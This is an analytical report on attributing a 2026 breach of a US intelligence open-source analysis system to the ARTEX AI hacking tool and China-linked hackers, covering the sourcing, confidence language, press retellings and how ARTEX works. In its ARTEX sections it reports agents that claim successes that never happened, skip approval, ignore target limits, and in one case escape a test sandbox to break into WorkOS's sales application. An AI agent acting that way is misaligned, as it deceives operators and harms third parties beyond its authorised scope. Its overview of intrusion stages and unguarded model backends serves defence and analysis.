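# Attribution of the November 2026 CIA and ODNI breach to the ARTEX AI tool and to China

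## The breach and how a cyberattack is attributed

In November 2026 the public learned that hackers had broken into an unclassified computer system that the CIA and other US spy agencies use to study publicly available information. Hackers tied to China are "most likely responsible", according to a New York Times report of 4 December quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). US officials believe the hackers used ARTEX, a program released in July 2026 in which AI agents carry out the stages of a break-in. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Attribution means finding out who carried out a cyberattack and on whose behalf. In this case, the public knows the result mainly from officials who have talked to reporters.

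### The system and its contents

The New York Times broke the story on 24 November, in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The article's sources described the breached network as an open-source intelligence analysis system, which searches public, unclassified material for anything of intelligence value. In intelligence work, "open-source" refers to material that anyone can look up or buy. ARTEX is also open-source, but in the software sense that anyone may copy its code.

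The system served the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Two of the Times' sources named a third victim, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps. There may be more victims. The Times wrote of "at least" two agencies besides the CIA, and *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026) repeated the newspaper's report that the breach had probably exposed information at other government agencies as well.

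Open-source intelligence can include social media posts, satellite images, commercial data sets and other online material. Losing much of this is harmless, since a foreign spy could find it without a breach. But some of it comes from data vendors, and the Times noted that such data can be highly revealing, especially when someone combines data sets.

The larger worry is that intruders could learn how analysts use the material. Ben Bernstein, who manages cybersecurity advisers at the security firm Huntress, told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that an intruder who can see what analysts search for and which topics they follow gets a good picture of US intelligence priorities and blind spots without opening a classified file. Bernstein was talking about systems of this kind in general, and nobody has said publicly that the intruders saw any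 search records. The theft of a year of analysts' queries might do the agencies much more harm than the theft of some purchased satellite images, which would do little.

Such a system is also easier to reach than most of a spy agency's systems. The agencies generally keep classified networks off the internet, but analysts of open sources need to visit outside websites, according to Washington Post reporting repeated by WSB-TV in *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). Far more people can reach a network connected to the internet than a classified one, so the breach alone is weak evidence of who was responsible, even if hacking the CIA sounds like something only a powerful state could do.

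### What is not known

No account published on 24 or 25 November gives the date the intruders got in. The agencies had "recently" discovered the breach, which gives only a latest possible date. The date of entry matters because ARTEX became public in July. If the network's logs showed an entry before then, the intruders either got in by some other means or had the program before it was public, and the second possibility would point towards people close to its developer.

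How the hackers got in is equally unclear. Some of the Times' sources believed they used ARTEX, but even if they did, that would not identify the software flaw or stolen password that gave them access. The paper's reporters also could not learn what information the breach had exposed. This weakens any argument from motive, because the theft of saleable data would suggest a different kind of hacker than the theft of analysts' search histories.

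The agencies have disclosed very little. An ODNI official told CNN, as quoted by WSB-TV, that "There have been no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems." This does not rule out spying, because a spy can copy files without disrupting anything. The CIA declined to comment to the Times and to CyberScoop, the news site for which Starks writes, and the NGA did not respond to the Times. However, Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) says an unnamed CIA official told the Washington Examiner that there had been a disruption to an unclassified network and that it was over. The FBI referred Newsweek's Backus and Miller to the CIA. None of these replies mentioned ARTEX or China.

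There is little doubt that the breach happened. Starks's own source confirmed it and called the exposure limited. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, cited one person who confirmed it and a second who said that the agencies had dealt with it. Reporters in Washington often talk to the same few people, so these confirmations may be less independent than they look, but the ODNI and CIA officials' remarks would make little sense if nothing had occurred. Starks's article mentions neither ARTEX nor China, so his confirmation is evidence that the breach happened but not of who was responsible.

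### Several questions in one

Attributing a cyberattack involves several separate questions: which tool the intruders used, who operated it, whom the operators were working for, and, when several victims turn up at about the same time, whether one group attacked them all. Each question depends on different evidence and is prone to different errors, so a good answer to one does not settle the others.

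In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin similarly distinguishes between attributing an incident to a machine, to the person operating it, and to the party ultimately responsible. Which one matters depends on the purpose of the attribution. A network administrator can block an intruder using only the machine's address, but a prosecutor needs to identify a person. A president considering sanctions needs to know whether a government was behind that person, and may not much care about the person's name.

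Officials and reporters have said most about the tool in the ARTEX case, so it comes first here. Investigators can identify a program from the files it leaves or from its pattern of behaviour on a network. But since anyone may copy ARTEX, identifying it does not show who used it. Analysts can also identify the operator without identifying the tool. For example, an agency that had intercepted the hackers' messages could correctly identify them even if it was wrong about which software they used.

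On the second and third questions, the press tends to use the phrase "China-linked" without separating who carried out the attack from who sponsored it. Western officials say that China's intelligence services work alongside a vast network of contractors and that both have hacked US agencies and companies for years, according to a Times article carried by The Straits Times. Beijing routinely denies this. A China-linked hacker might therefore be a serving intelligence officer, an employee of a firm with a government contract, or someone who breaks in first and looks for a buyer afterwards. The Chinese state would have ordered the attack in only some of these cases. A Political Wire headline omitted both this distinction and the uncertainty by attributing the hack to China, although the sentence quoted beneath it described hackers tied to China as "most likely" responsible.

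An official attribution can also stop partway along the chain. A Congressional Research Service list of past attacks includes Salt Typhoon, the 2024 campaign against US telecommunications companies. The US government blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers, but the entry names no particular agency or firm as the perpetrator.

The last question is whether several break-ins form one campaign, since the reports of 4 December covered more than the spy agencies' system. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) lists systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, and AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) refers to several government agencies. Evidence from one victim's network helps identify who breached another's only if the same group was behind both. Use of the same tool is weak evidence of a single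 group when the tool is free to download.

### The evidence analysts use

ODNI, a victim in this case, also wrote the US government's guidance on attribution, *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises the method. Investigators first examine the intruders' methods (known as tradecraft), any malware used to get in, and what the malware did once inside, such as recording keystrokes or encrypting files. Next they look for the infrastructure, above all the servers the intruders used to send commands to the malware. They combine this evidence with analysis of intent, or why someone would choose this victim, and with outside material such as reports from cybersecurity firms, think tanks and the press. Before naming anyone, they are supposed to test their hypotheses against several sources and take rival theories seriously.

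All of these kinds of evidence can mislead. One group can copy another's methods. Hackers can rent servers or take over a stranger's, so a server's location may not reveal where they are. Capable groups set up new infrastructure for each attack so that nobody can connect it with the last one. They also disguise their activity as ordinary traffic and delete the records of it. Malware is strong evidence when only one group has it, but much weaker when it is widely available. Intent doesn't narrow the field much in this case, because almost any foreign intelligence service would want access to the CIA's information.

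Under the guide, attribution depends mostly on agreement between different kinds of evidence. A familiar piece of malware is a lead. It begins to support a case if it is also controlled from a server that investigators already tie to a particular group and used on a victim that the group has reason to target, provided the clues did not all come from the same source. On 24 November the Times' sources named only one piece of evidence, the use of ARTEX. They mentioned it as one of "some initial signs", so there were others that they did not describe.

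Intelligence agencies can also draw on sources that outsiders do not see. Lin lists informants and intercepted communications among the ingredients of attribution, along with technical forensics, history and geopolitics. A single intercepted message from a hacker to a superior could establish who carried out an attack and for whom, when months of malware analysis might establish neither. The Congressional Research Service points out that private firms usually lack such material and have generally avoided blaming governments. They attribute an attack to a group of hackers whom they track under a codename or a label such as APT, for "advanced persistent threat". A firm usually identifies the operator in the chain and leaves governments to identify the sponsor.

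Official claims are hard to judge from outside. Officials who sound surer than the published evidence allows may have intercepted communications, or they may be relying too heavily on the same clue that everyone else has. Still, attribution is far from hopeless. The Congressional Research Service lists 44 campaigns between 2012 and 2024 that the US government has publicly attributed to hackers acting for states.

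### Probability and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets standard terms for US intelligence analysts to express uncertainty and gives each term a range of probabilities.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
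| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" is a weaker word here than many readers would guess. An analyst may use it for something that has a 40 percent chance of being false. The phrase in the Times, "most likely", is not in the table. It could mean "very likely", or it could mean that China is the leading suspect among several, which is possible at well under 50 percent. The directive applies to analysts writing intelligence assessments, not to officials speaking to a newspaper or reporters paraphrasing them.

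An attribution that combines two uncertain judgements is less likely to be right than either judgement alone. In an invented example, an analyst puts the chance that the operators were China-linked at 85 percent ("very likely") and the chance that, if so, they were following state orders at 60 percent ("likely"). The chance that China-linked hackers broke in on the orders of the Chinese state is then 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51, a "roughly even chance". The analyst could truthfully say that China-linked hackers were very likely responsible while putting the chance of a state-ordered breach at about even.

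Analysts state the probability that a conclusion is true separately from their confidence level, which describes how good the grounds for that estimate are. Under Directive 203, confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Two analysts might both put China's responsibility at 70 percent, one after a day with a single suspicious file and the other after two months with complete server logs. One new discovery could change the first analyst's estimate greatly but would probably shift the second's only a little. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

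In practice, the two scales get mixed up. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, complained in a paper written around 2019 and released five years later that the directive had never defined the confidence levels and that agencies used different criteria to apply them. All of the agencies gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions in the argument, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deliberate deception, which is rarely small in hacking cases. The paper also shows that the two scales are not fully independent. An analyst can sensibly have moderate confidence in a judgement that one country will "probably" invade another, but it makes no sense to have low confidence in a judgement that it will "almost certainly" invade, because poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

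ODNI's attribution guide defines the confidence levels in a way that blurs the line Directive 203 draws between probability and evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, high confidence means that investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the accused party is responsible, with no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to a particular actor but has significant gaps. Because belief beyond a reasonable doubt concerns probability as much as evidence, "high confidence" in a cyber attribution is a stronger claim than the same words might be in another kind of intelligence assessment.

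By these definitions, the attribution to China was low confidence at best on 24 November. The Times' sources said that investigators did not know who was responsible but had some early signs that suggested China. The sources did not use the term "low confidence", and officials who talk to reporters rarely do. When an official describes colleagues as "quite confident", the phrase belongs to neither scale, so a reader cannot tell whether the official means that the evidence is good, that the conclusion is probable, or both.

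## What was reported between 24 November and 4 December 2026

The public case against China rests almost entirely on two New York Times articles, published on 24 November and 4 December. CyberScoop and Nextgov/FCW, a publication that covers federal technology, confirmed the breach through their own sources. The rest of the press has mostly repeated the Times's reporting on the link to China.

### The first Times report

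Dustin Volz, Tyler Pager and Julian E. Barnes wrote the 24 November article, which The Straits Times reprinted. Their anonymous sources were US officials and "other people familiar with the matter". The reporters did not describe the second group further, so it could include investigators, contractors, congressional staff or anyone else who had heard about the inquiry.

The number of sources varied by claim. The reporters attributed the breach, and the assurance that it had not put classified material at risk, to their sources as a group. Two people named the NGA and ODNI as victims, and one of them said the problem was over. "Some" of the sources made the claim about ARTEX. Two people made the claim about China, but the reporters did not say whether they were the same two who had named the NGA.

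The reporters wrote that the intrusion "was believed to have been carried out by hackers who used" ARTEX, without saying who believed this. It was probably investigators, but the sources could also have been giving their own view. The reporters cited no file, log entry or pattern of behaviour as evidence, so a reader cannot tell whether someone found a copy of the program on the network or only thought the attack looked like one carried out with ARTEX.

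The wording on China was weaker still. According to the two people, investigators did not know who was responsible, but "some initial signs, including the use of Artex" suggested that China "may" be behind the breach. The sources presented this as a suspicion, and it depends partly on the claim about the tool. If investigators were wrong to identify the tool as ARTEX, the only publicly described sign of China's involvement would no longer hold.

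The same article covered recent incidents at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Hackers had reportedly broken into the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that police forces across the US share, and an Agriculture Department employee said that a cybersecurity incident had taken some internal applications offline. The reporters did not connect either incident with ARTEX or China.

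The article seems to have changed in its first few hours. Slashdot's *US Spy Agencies Suffer Breach of Some Unclassified Information* (2026) quotes an opening that names only the CIA and ODNI as victims, while the copy in The Straits Times opens with the CIA and "at least two other spy agencies". The shorter list is probably earlier. Outlets summarising "the Times report" that evening may therefore not all have read the same text.

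### What CyberScoop and Nextgov/FCW added

Starks published his CyberScoop article at about 5 p.m. that day, Washington time. He credited the Times with breaking the story and had one source of his own, who said that the hack had not affected classified networks and that no other systems were "currently at risk". He did not mention ARTEX or China, but his source may have declined to confirm the Times's claims about them, or he may never have asked, so the omission is not evidence against those claims.

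Nextgov/FCW's first report, by DiMolfetta, followed about 45 minutes later and relied on two people, one of whom said the disruption had not affected classified systems. Defense One carries the same article, so the two publications count as one outlet here.

It is harder to establish whether Nextgov/FCW also had independent grounds for naming ARTEX. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) cites another security news site, The Record, as saying that both the Times and Nextgov/FCW had reported the alleged use of ARTEX. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* credits Nextgov/FCW with reporting that the tool "is believed to have been used". Neither traces the claim to one of DiMolfetta's two sources. The wording is close to that of the Times, so DiMolfetta may have been repeating the newspaper, though two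 reporters talking to the same official could also have used the same phrase. Nextgov/FCW is therefore a second independent outlet reporting the breach, but only possibly a second one reporting the use of ARTEX. Bureau of AI's summary of the coverage describes the attackers as unknown.

ThreatRoundup noted on 25 November that the CIA and ODNI had not confirmed the use of ARTEX or named anyone as responsible. It added that nobody had published any indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as files or network addresses, that show a particular intruder or tool was present. Outside researchers therefore could not compare this break-in with other attacks that used ARTEX, and had to take the identification on trust.

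Nextgov/FCW covered the tool again on 1 December. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes security-testing software turning up in real intrusions. Amazon executives told DiMolfetta that attackers using such tools can move fast and blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces. This makes it more believable that investigators could have recognised ARTEX, but the executives were talking about such tools in general.

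The early accounts also disagree about the number of other break-ins. Starks described the breach as the latest in a series of intrusions affecting US security agencies, including one at the National Security Agency (NSA). The Times wrote that the NSA's internal classified network had been down for days, but that officials and businesses said a cyberattack was not the cause. The two articles may be describing different events. If they are describing the same one, CyberScoop counted at least one intrusion too many, and its series is weaker evidence of a single campaign.

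### The second Times report

On Friday 4 December, Volz and Barnes published another article on the story with a third reporter, Glenn Thrush. In the opening sentence, which Political Wire quoted, they wrote that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several recent intrusions into government systems. Later in the article, the attribution was firmer for some victims than for others.

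According to the summary in Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), officials said they were quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the analysis system. For the FBI's NCIC, officials and cybersecurity experts said only that China-linked hackers using ARTEX had "likely" carried out the attack. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) used similar wording for both the NCIC and the Agriculture Department, and attributed it to "some" officials and experts.

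Inquisitr, which uses AI tools to produce its stories, printed "quite confident" without quotation marks, so the phrase may be the Times's own or a paraphrase. IANS, an Indian news agency, quoted the newspaper as saying that officials were now "more confident", and Constantin's summary, published two days after the article, also has that phrase. The Times may well have used both. Unlike "quite confident", "more confident" only means that the officials' confidence had risen, and on 24 November it had started from very little. An official whose estimate of the likelihood of China's guilt rose from 30 to 50 percent would be more confident and still undecided. The words "most likely" in the opening sentence suggest that the officials had moved further than that, though not how far.

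The summaries also differ over which breaches the firmer wording covered. IANS applied "more confident" to all three intrusions, while Inquisitr and Constantin used the firmer wording only for the analysis system and "likely" for the others. The second version is more plausible, partly because two summaries give it. It also fits the Times report of 24 November, which mentioned a suspicion of China only for the analysis system and so gave no earlier level of confidence to compare with for the FBI or Agriculture Department breaches.

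| | 24 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | US officials and other people familiar with the matter | US officials and cybersecurity experts |
| ARTEX and the analysis system | "believed", according to some of the people | part of the description of the attacks |
| China and the analysis system | "may" be behind it, according to two people; investigators do not know | officials "quite confident" (Inquisitr) or "more confident" (IANS) |
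| FBI's NCIC | breach under investigation; no tool or culprit | "likely" China-linked hackers using ARTEX |
| Agriculture Department | incident at the department; no tool or culprit | likely China-linked hackers using ARTEX, according to some officials and experts |
| Extent | unclear what information the breach exposed | unclear how serious any of the breaches were |

The language about the tool also became firmer. In November, some of the sources relayed a belief that the hackers had used ARTEX. The opening sentence of the December article applies "most likely" to the hackers' ties to China but includes the AI hacking tool in its description of the attacks without qualification. Neither Inquisitr nor IANS mentions a new finding that would explain the change. Investigators may have settled the point by then, or the claim may have come to be treated as background after ten days without a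 challenge.

According to IANS, the Times could not say how serious any of the breaches were, or whether the activity went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in similar efforts before. An intruder who deliberately targeted the CIA's analysts probably wanted intelligence, but if an automated sweep of the internet happened to find an opening in their network, the breach would be much weaker evidence of who was behind it or what they wanted.

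### Why officials had become surer

The published summaries give few reasons for the change. Inquisitr, citing a New York Post story based on the Times's reporting, reported that officials grew more confident after investigating the breaches. It did not report what they found or whether any of it was new.

The New York Post also called the use of ARTEX in all three attacks a major sign that China was involved. But ARTEX was already one of the "initial signs" on 24 November, when investigators did not know who was responsible. Its use against the analysis system can't explain why they later became surer, unless they had since learned something about the tool or its users. The new element was its apparent use against the FBI and the Agriculture Department. That would strengthen the case that China attacked the CIA's system only if one group had carried out all three attacks, and officials and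 experts were less sure about the other two attacks than about the first. The reasoning also risks being circular, because it could use ARTEX to link the attacks into one campaign and then use that campaign to give ARTEX more weight.

According to the article's Spanish translation, Infobae's *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026), officials and experts found it unusual for hackers to succeed on so many fronts at once. They took this as a sign that AI was making it easier for Chinese hackers to break in. Their reasoning starts from the assumption that the hackers were Chinese and offers an explanation for their success. A criminal group with the same software could have carried out as many break-ins at once.

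The reporters also noted that Beijing's intelligence services have spent at least 15 years trying to get into sensitive US government networks. That history is a good reason to treat China as a leading suspect, but it was already known on 24 November, so it doesn't explain the change either. The December article did include one piece of outside technical research, by SpyCloud, on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented.

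Some of the shift may have come from public events between the two reports. According to IANS, Microsoft said on 25 November that state-sponsored and criminal groups, including the China-linked Salt Typhoon, had used ARTEX. Officials who read this might reasonably have thought China a more likely culprit, even without new evidence from the CIA's network. A 30 November alert from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have given them less reason to suspect China, because it described intrusions with ARTEX and similar tools but did not attribute them to any country.

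The second article is better read as a later account from inside the same investigation than as an independent check on the first, since Volz and Barnes worked on both and some of their sources may have been the same people. It still adds some support for the attribution to China. In November the officials had a hunch that China was responsible, which further work could easily have overturned. Ten days later, with more evidence than they were sharing, they leaned further towards it. If they had found signs of a criminal gang in Eastern Europe, they would probably have become more guarded. But they could also have moved this way because they settled on China early and read everything afterwards in that light, and the two articles are not enough to tell which happened.

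### How retellings changed the claim

The most common change was to drop the uncertainty from the headline. Constantin's headline on The Next Web, a technology site, states that China-linked hackers "used" ARTEX to breach the CIA and FBI, but the article describes them as "most likely" behind the breaches. AsiaOne ran a Reuters story under a similarly flat headline, though the first sentence says that the hackers "are suspected". In Gulf News, Pavithran's *US agency breaches raise alarm* has a headline saying that China-linked hackers "use AI to target" the two agencies' systems, while its summary includes "reportedly". AsiaOne and The Next Web both added "NYT reports" to the headlines on their pages, which attributes the claim but does not indicate how sure the officials were.

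Other outlets kept the doubt in their headlines, so lack of space does not explain its omission. IANS and Inquisitr used "likely", as did Deccan Chronicle in *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026). YAC News used "suspected" in *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026), and its summary added that some of the intrusions were still unconfirmed.

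A second group of changes affected who was blamed. The headline of PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) turned "China-affiliated hackers" into "Chinese operatives", which suggests government employees, though the summary beneath it kept the looser term and "most likely". Political Wire's headline went further and blamed China itself. The Reuters text on AsiaOne calls the attacks the latest sign that "state-backed" hackers are using AI, and later mentions the "attribution of the AI-driven hacking campaign". Those phrases imply that a state supported the hackers and that the break-ins formed one campaign. According to the summaries of what they told the Times, the officials had said only that the hackers were tied to or affiliated with China.

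The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* contains the plainest factual error. The headline on the page refers to "classified CIA, FBI systems", but the Reuters text beneath it refers to "sensitive networks". The CIA's analysts used an unclassified system. An editor could easily take "sensitive" to mean "classified", but the error makes the breach look far more serious. It also unfairly strengthens the case that a state was responsible, because a hacker who gets into a classified network is much more likely to have a government's resources.

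Infobae's translation has a similar problem. It translates "sensitive" networks as "confidenciales", which can also mean an official grade of secrecy. It also translates "most likely" as "muy probable", or "very likely". Only "very likely" is on the official scale of probabilities, so a reader who knew the scale and saw only the Spanish text could conclude that officials had given a much more precise estimate than they had.

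The French site Le Fil IA announced in the headline of *ARTEX a encore frappé* (2026) that ARTEX had struck again and that "the AI" was suspected of hacking a CIA network, as if no person had chosen the target. The site's AI agents wrote the piece from an article on another French site, 01net, and published it without a human reading it first. The piece also attributes the claim about ARTEX to two sources close to the investigation. The Times had attributed that claim to "some" people. Its figure of two was for the claims about China and the additional victims, and was attached to the ARTEX claim at some point in the retelling.

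Some summaries contained errors that the articles themselves did not. An AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' article says investigators suspect China. The article says that investigators do not know who was responsible and that two people familiar with the matter pointed to early signs of Chinese involvement. The description that CyberScoop supplies to search engines says the CIA and ODNI confirmed the breach. In Starks's article, an anonymous source confirmed it, the CIA declined to comment, and ODNI did not immediately respond.

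Some later reports could also mislead readers about when the break-in happened, because they included timing that the first accounts did not. Inquisitr, citing The Independent, places the CIA hack shortly after an attack on the FBI "in late November". The public learned of the two breaches in that order, but the first accounts did not date the CIA break-in. ThreatRoundup, citing The Record, writes that at least two other spy agencies were reportedly hit "the same day". The Times had reported breaches at two agencies besides the CIA, one of them ODNI, but had not said that they happened on the same day.

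### Which outlets could check the claim

At least two outlets said they could not confirm the December report. In the early Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the agency said it "could not independently verify" the report. EconoTimes said much the same in *Report Says Chinese-Linked Hackers Likely Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2026). These statements do not count against the Times, because Reuters had only hours to find officials willing to discuss a secret investigation, and the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond to its questions. Still, Reuters is an international news agency with reporters in Washington, and it had tried and did not yet have a source of its own.

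The later Reuters version on AsiaOne omits that statement, but it still attributes the claim to the Times and cites no source of its own for it. It adds that CISA declined to comment and that Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the news "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA. Thompson was responding to a newspaper article and did not claim to have confirmed it, though members of that committee may hear things in private briefings that reporters do not.

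## How ARTEX works and how its use is detected

The case against China starts with the claim that the hackers who broke into the analysis system used ARTEX. Investigators with the network's logs could probably tell whether this is true, because ARTEX's attacks are noisy and can leave odd scraps of its own text behind. Outsiders cannot check this without technical evidence from the breach, and several other programs attack in much the same way.

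### What the program does

ARTEX is a penetration testing program. Its stated purpose is to find weaknesses in systems by breaking into them with their owners' permission. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, the user sets a goal in everyday language, and AI agents turn it into computer commands and then need little further help.

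*ARTEX and beyond* (Cisco Talos, 2026) describes a planner agent that splits the goal into tasks and worker agents that carry them out with security tools. The program records the machines it has found, their weaknesses and its own progress in a shared graph, a map of linked findings. If an operator asked whether an outsider could reach a company's customer records, one agent might list the company's public websites while another looked at their login pages. The planner could then set new tasks based on what they found. The operator follows the work in a web console that runs on the operator's own server.

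ARTEX has no language model of its own. It relies on an outside model for reasoning and acts on the answers. The models the FBI lists are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' copies that researchers had examined, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their being capable, fairly cheap and apparently compliant. When the operator presented the work as penetration testing, they showed no sign of guardrails, the limits that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

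Price matters because agents query the model repeatedly. Poireault (2026) reports in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* that researchers at the security company Check Point found agents running large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars. A hacker in any country would have the same reasons to choose DeepSeek, so its use is poor evidence of nationality.

Check Point also found that the agents fail at tasks and report successes that never happened. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a person steered the agents at key decision points in one campaign that the security company CrowdStrike studied.

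Agents can also attack targets their operator never chose. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes a code review by Café Security Research, which found that ARTEX skips the approval step for every agent. The program applies its limits on targets only to its own records, not to the commands that agents run. Zorz reports that while a researcher was testing ARTEX, an agent escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides a platform for software developers.

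Traces of ARTEX on the CIA's network would therefore not show that anyone had picked the CIA as a target. This breach is unlikely to have been a runaway experiment. Opportunistic probing, which the Times could not rule out, is more plausible.

### The FBI's alert

The FBI calls this type of alert a FLASH and cleared this one for unrestricted sharing. The alert came out 11 days before the Times reported the breach and does not mention the analysis system. It can help readers judge how ARTEX behaves, but not whether anyone used ARTEX against the CIA.

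YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) traces most of the case details in the FBI's alert to companies. One of them, Microsoft, reported that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (control of an account with special powers, such as an administrator's) in under three hours. The FBI gives no average time and no count of these fast intrusions, so three hours is better read as an example of what ARTEX can do than as its usual pace.

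The wording of the alert also seems to have changed. In one version, an attack on a cloud backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. In the summary that Salina Post reprinted six days later as *FBI warning* (2026), the attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to them. The second claim is much weaker, since an attempted sign-in can fail, but it is probably the right one, because Zorz and YAC News both describe attempted sign-ins and credit Microsoft with the finding.

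The FBI groups ARTEX's actions by the usual stages of a break-in. ARTEX's agents scout the target from outside, then get in through a flaw in a public application, a weak or stolen password, or a trusted partner's account. They set up a way to return, gain higher access privileges and explore the network. In some cases they have tried to move to other machines, but security software has blocked them. Human hackers go through the same stages, so investigators cannot identify ARTEX from the sequence alone.

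The kind of system ARTEX attacks is slightly more informative. The FBI says ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems on the edge of an organisation, such as supplier portals, employee applications and old services. An unclassified network that analysts use to visit outside websites might fit that description, but nobody has said publicly how well the agencies defended it.

### Release, withdrawal and surviving copies

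On 26 July 2026, a user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The Wall Street Journal has identified the user as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer, according to YAC News. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August, but the FBI also dates it to July and traces the first malicious use to August.

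On 7 October, CrowdStrike reported that a hacker had used ARTEX against a South Korean finance company. The next day, ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, denied any involvement and announced that the tool would get no more updates and would become closed source, meaning that the public could no longer see its code. YAC News points out that this leaves open whether the developer kept a private copy.

The withdrawal did little to limit the supply, because anyone who already had the code could keep, change and share it. Zorz writes that users had by then made more than 12,000 forks, or full copies of the project. The FBI estimated that the project had collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, in its first ten weeks. People usually bookmark a project more readily than they copy it, so the fork count looks high and may include later copies.

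An English translation appeared on the day of the withdrawal, and by 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks of its own, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). There is also a paid version, ARTEX PRO. Neither the FBI nor Google has named its seller.

Researchers gauge how widely ARTEX is used by scanning the internet for consoles that anyone can reach. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* on 5 November that the scanning company Censys had found 1,465 computers with an exposed console. The FBI gave a figure of more than 1,600 by early November. Greig attributes that figure to Censys too, so the company had probably updated its count.

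The number of operators could be higher than either figure, because scans miss consoles behind firewalls, as the FBI notes. It could also be lower. Poireault reports that about 650 of the 1,465 computers sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting, and a few customers could be running all of them. The other 815 or so look separate.

By late November, the security company Intezer had counted a much larger total of 8,427 internet addresses that had hosted an exposed console between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 90 percent first appeared after the withdrawal, and about 4,200 were online in the final week. The Hacker News cautions that many belong to researchers and authorised testers, and that a console is counted twice if it moves to a new address. News of the attacks may have attracted as many users as the withdrawal did.

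This growth makes the unknown date of the break-in more important. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. If investigators dated the first ARTEX activity on the analysis system to August, the list of possible operators would be fairly short, but if it began in November, there would be thousands.

### Speed at the expense of stealth

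Constantin quotes Joe Lin, chief executive of the US offensive hacking company Twenty, who told Nextgov/FCW that such tools let an attacker move very fast, but "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth". By depth, Lin presumably meant how thoroughly an intruder explores a network.

The published measurements support him on stealth. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes break-ins with more than 270 commands in an hour. A skilled person trying to stay hidden would work far more slowly. The FBI calls the traffic "forensically noisy", meaning it leaves plenty of evidence for investigators to find.

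The security company Tracebit tested how quickly ARTEX could be detected by running it 59 times on Amazon's cloud service against systems containing canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate user has a reason to touch (*ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, 2026). ARTEX touched a canary in every run, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and set up the test, so a network with fewer or worse decoys might not catch ARTEX as reliably. Still, touching a canary in all 59 runs suggests that the agents are not careful.

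A noisy attack can still succeed. Zorz describes a case reported by Microsoft in which an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. A security team could get the alert immediately and still respond too late. The noise is more useful afterwards, when investigators review the logs, if the intruders have not deleted them.

If the intruders were inside the analysis system for months without setting off an alarm, that would be a reason to doubt that ARTEX carried out the whole intrusion, but it would not rule out that they used it. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes hacking groups using the tool to speed up work they already did, such as scouting networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. A group could use ARTEX to find a way in and then continue quietly by hand. The logs would then contain an hour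 of intense activity followed by weeks of very little. Investigators could correctly identify ARTEX from that hour but learn almost nothing from it about what the group did in the following weeks.

### Traces that can identify ARTEX

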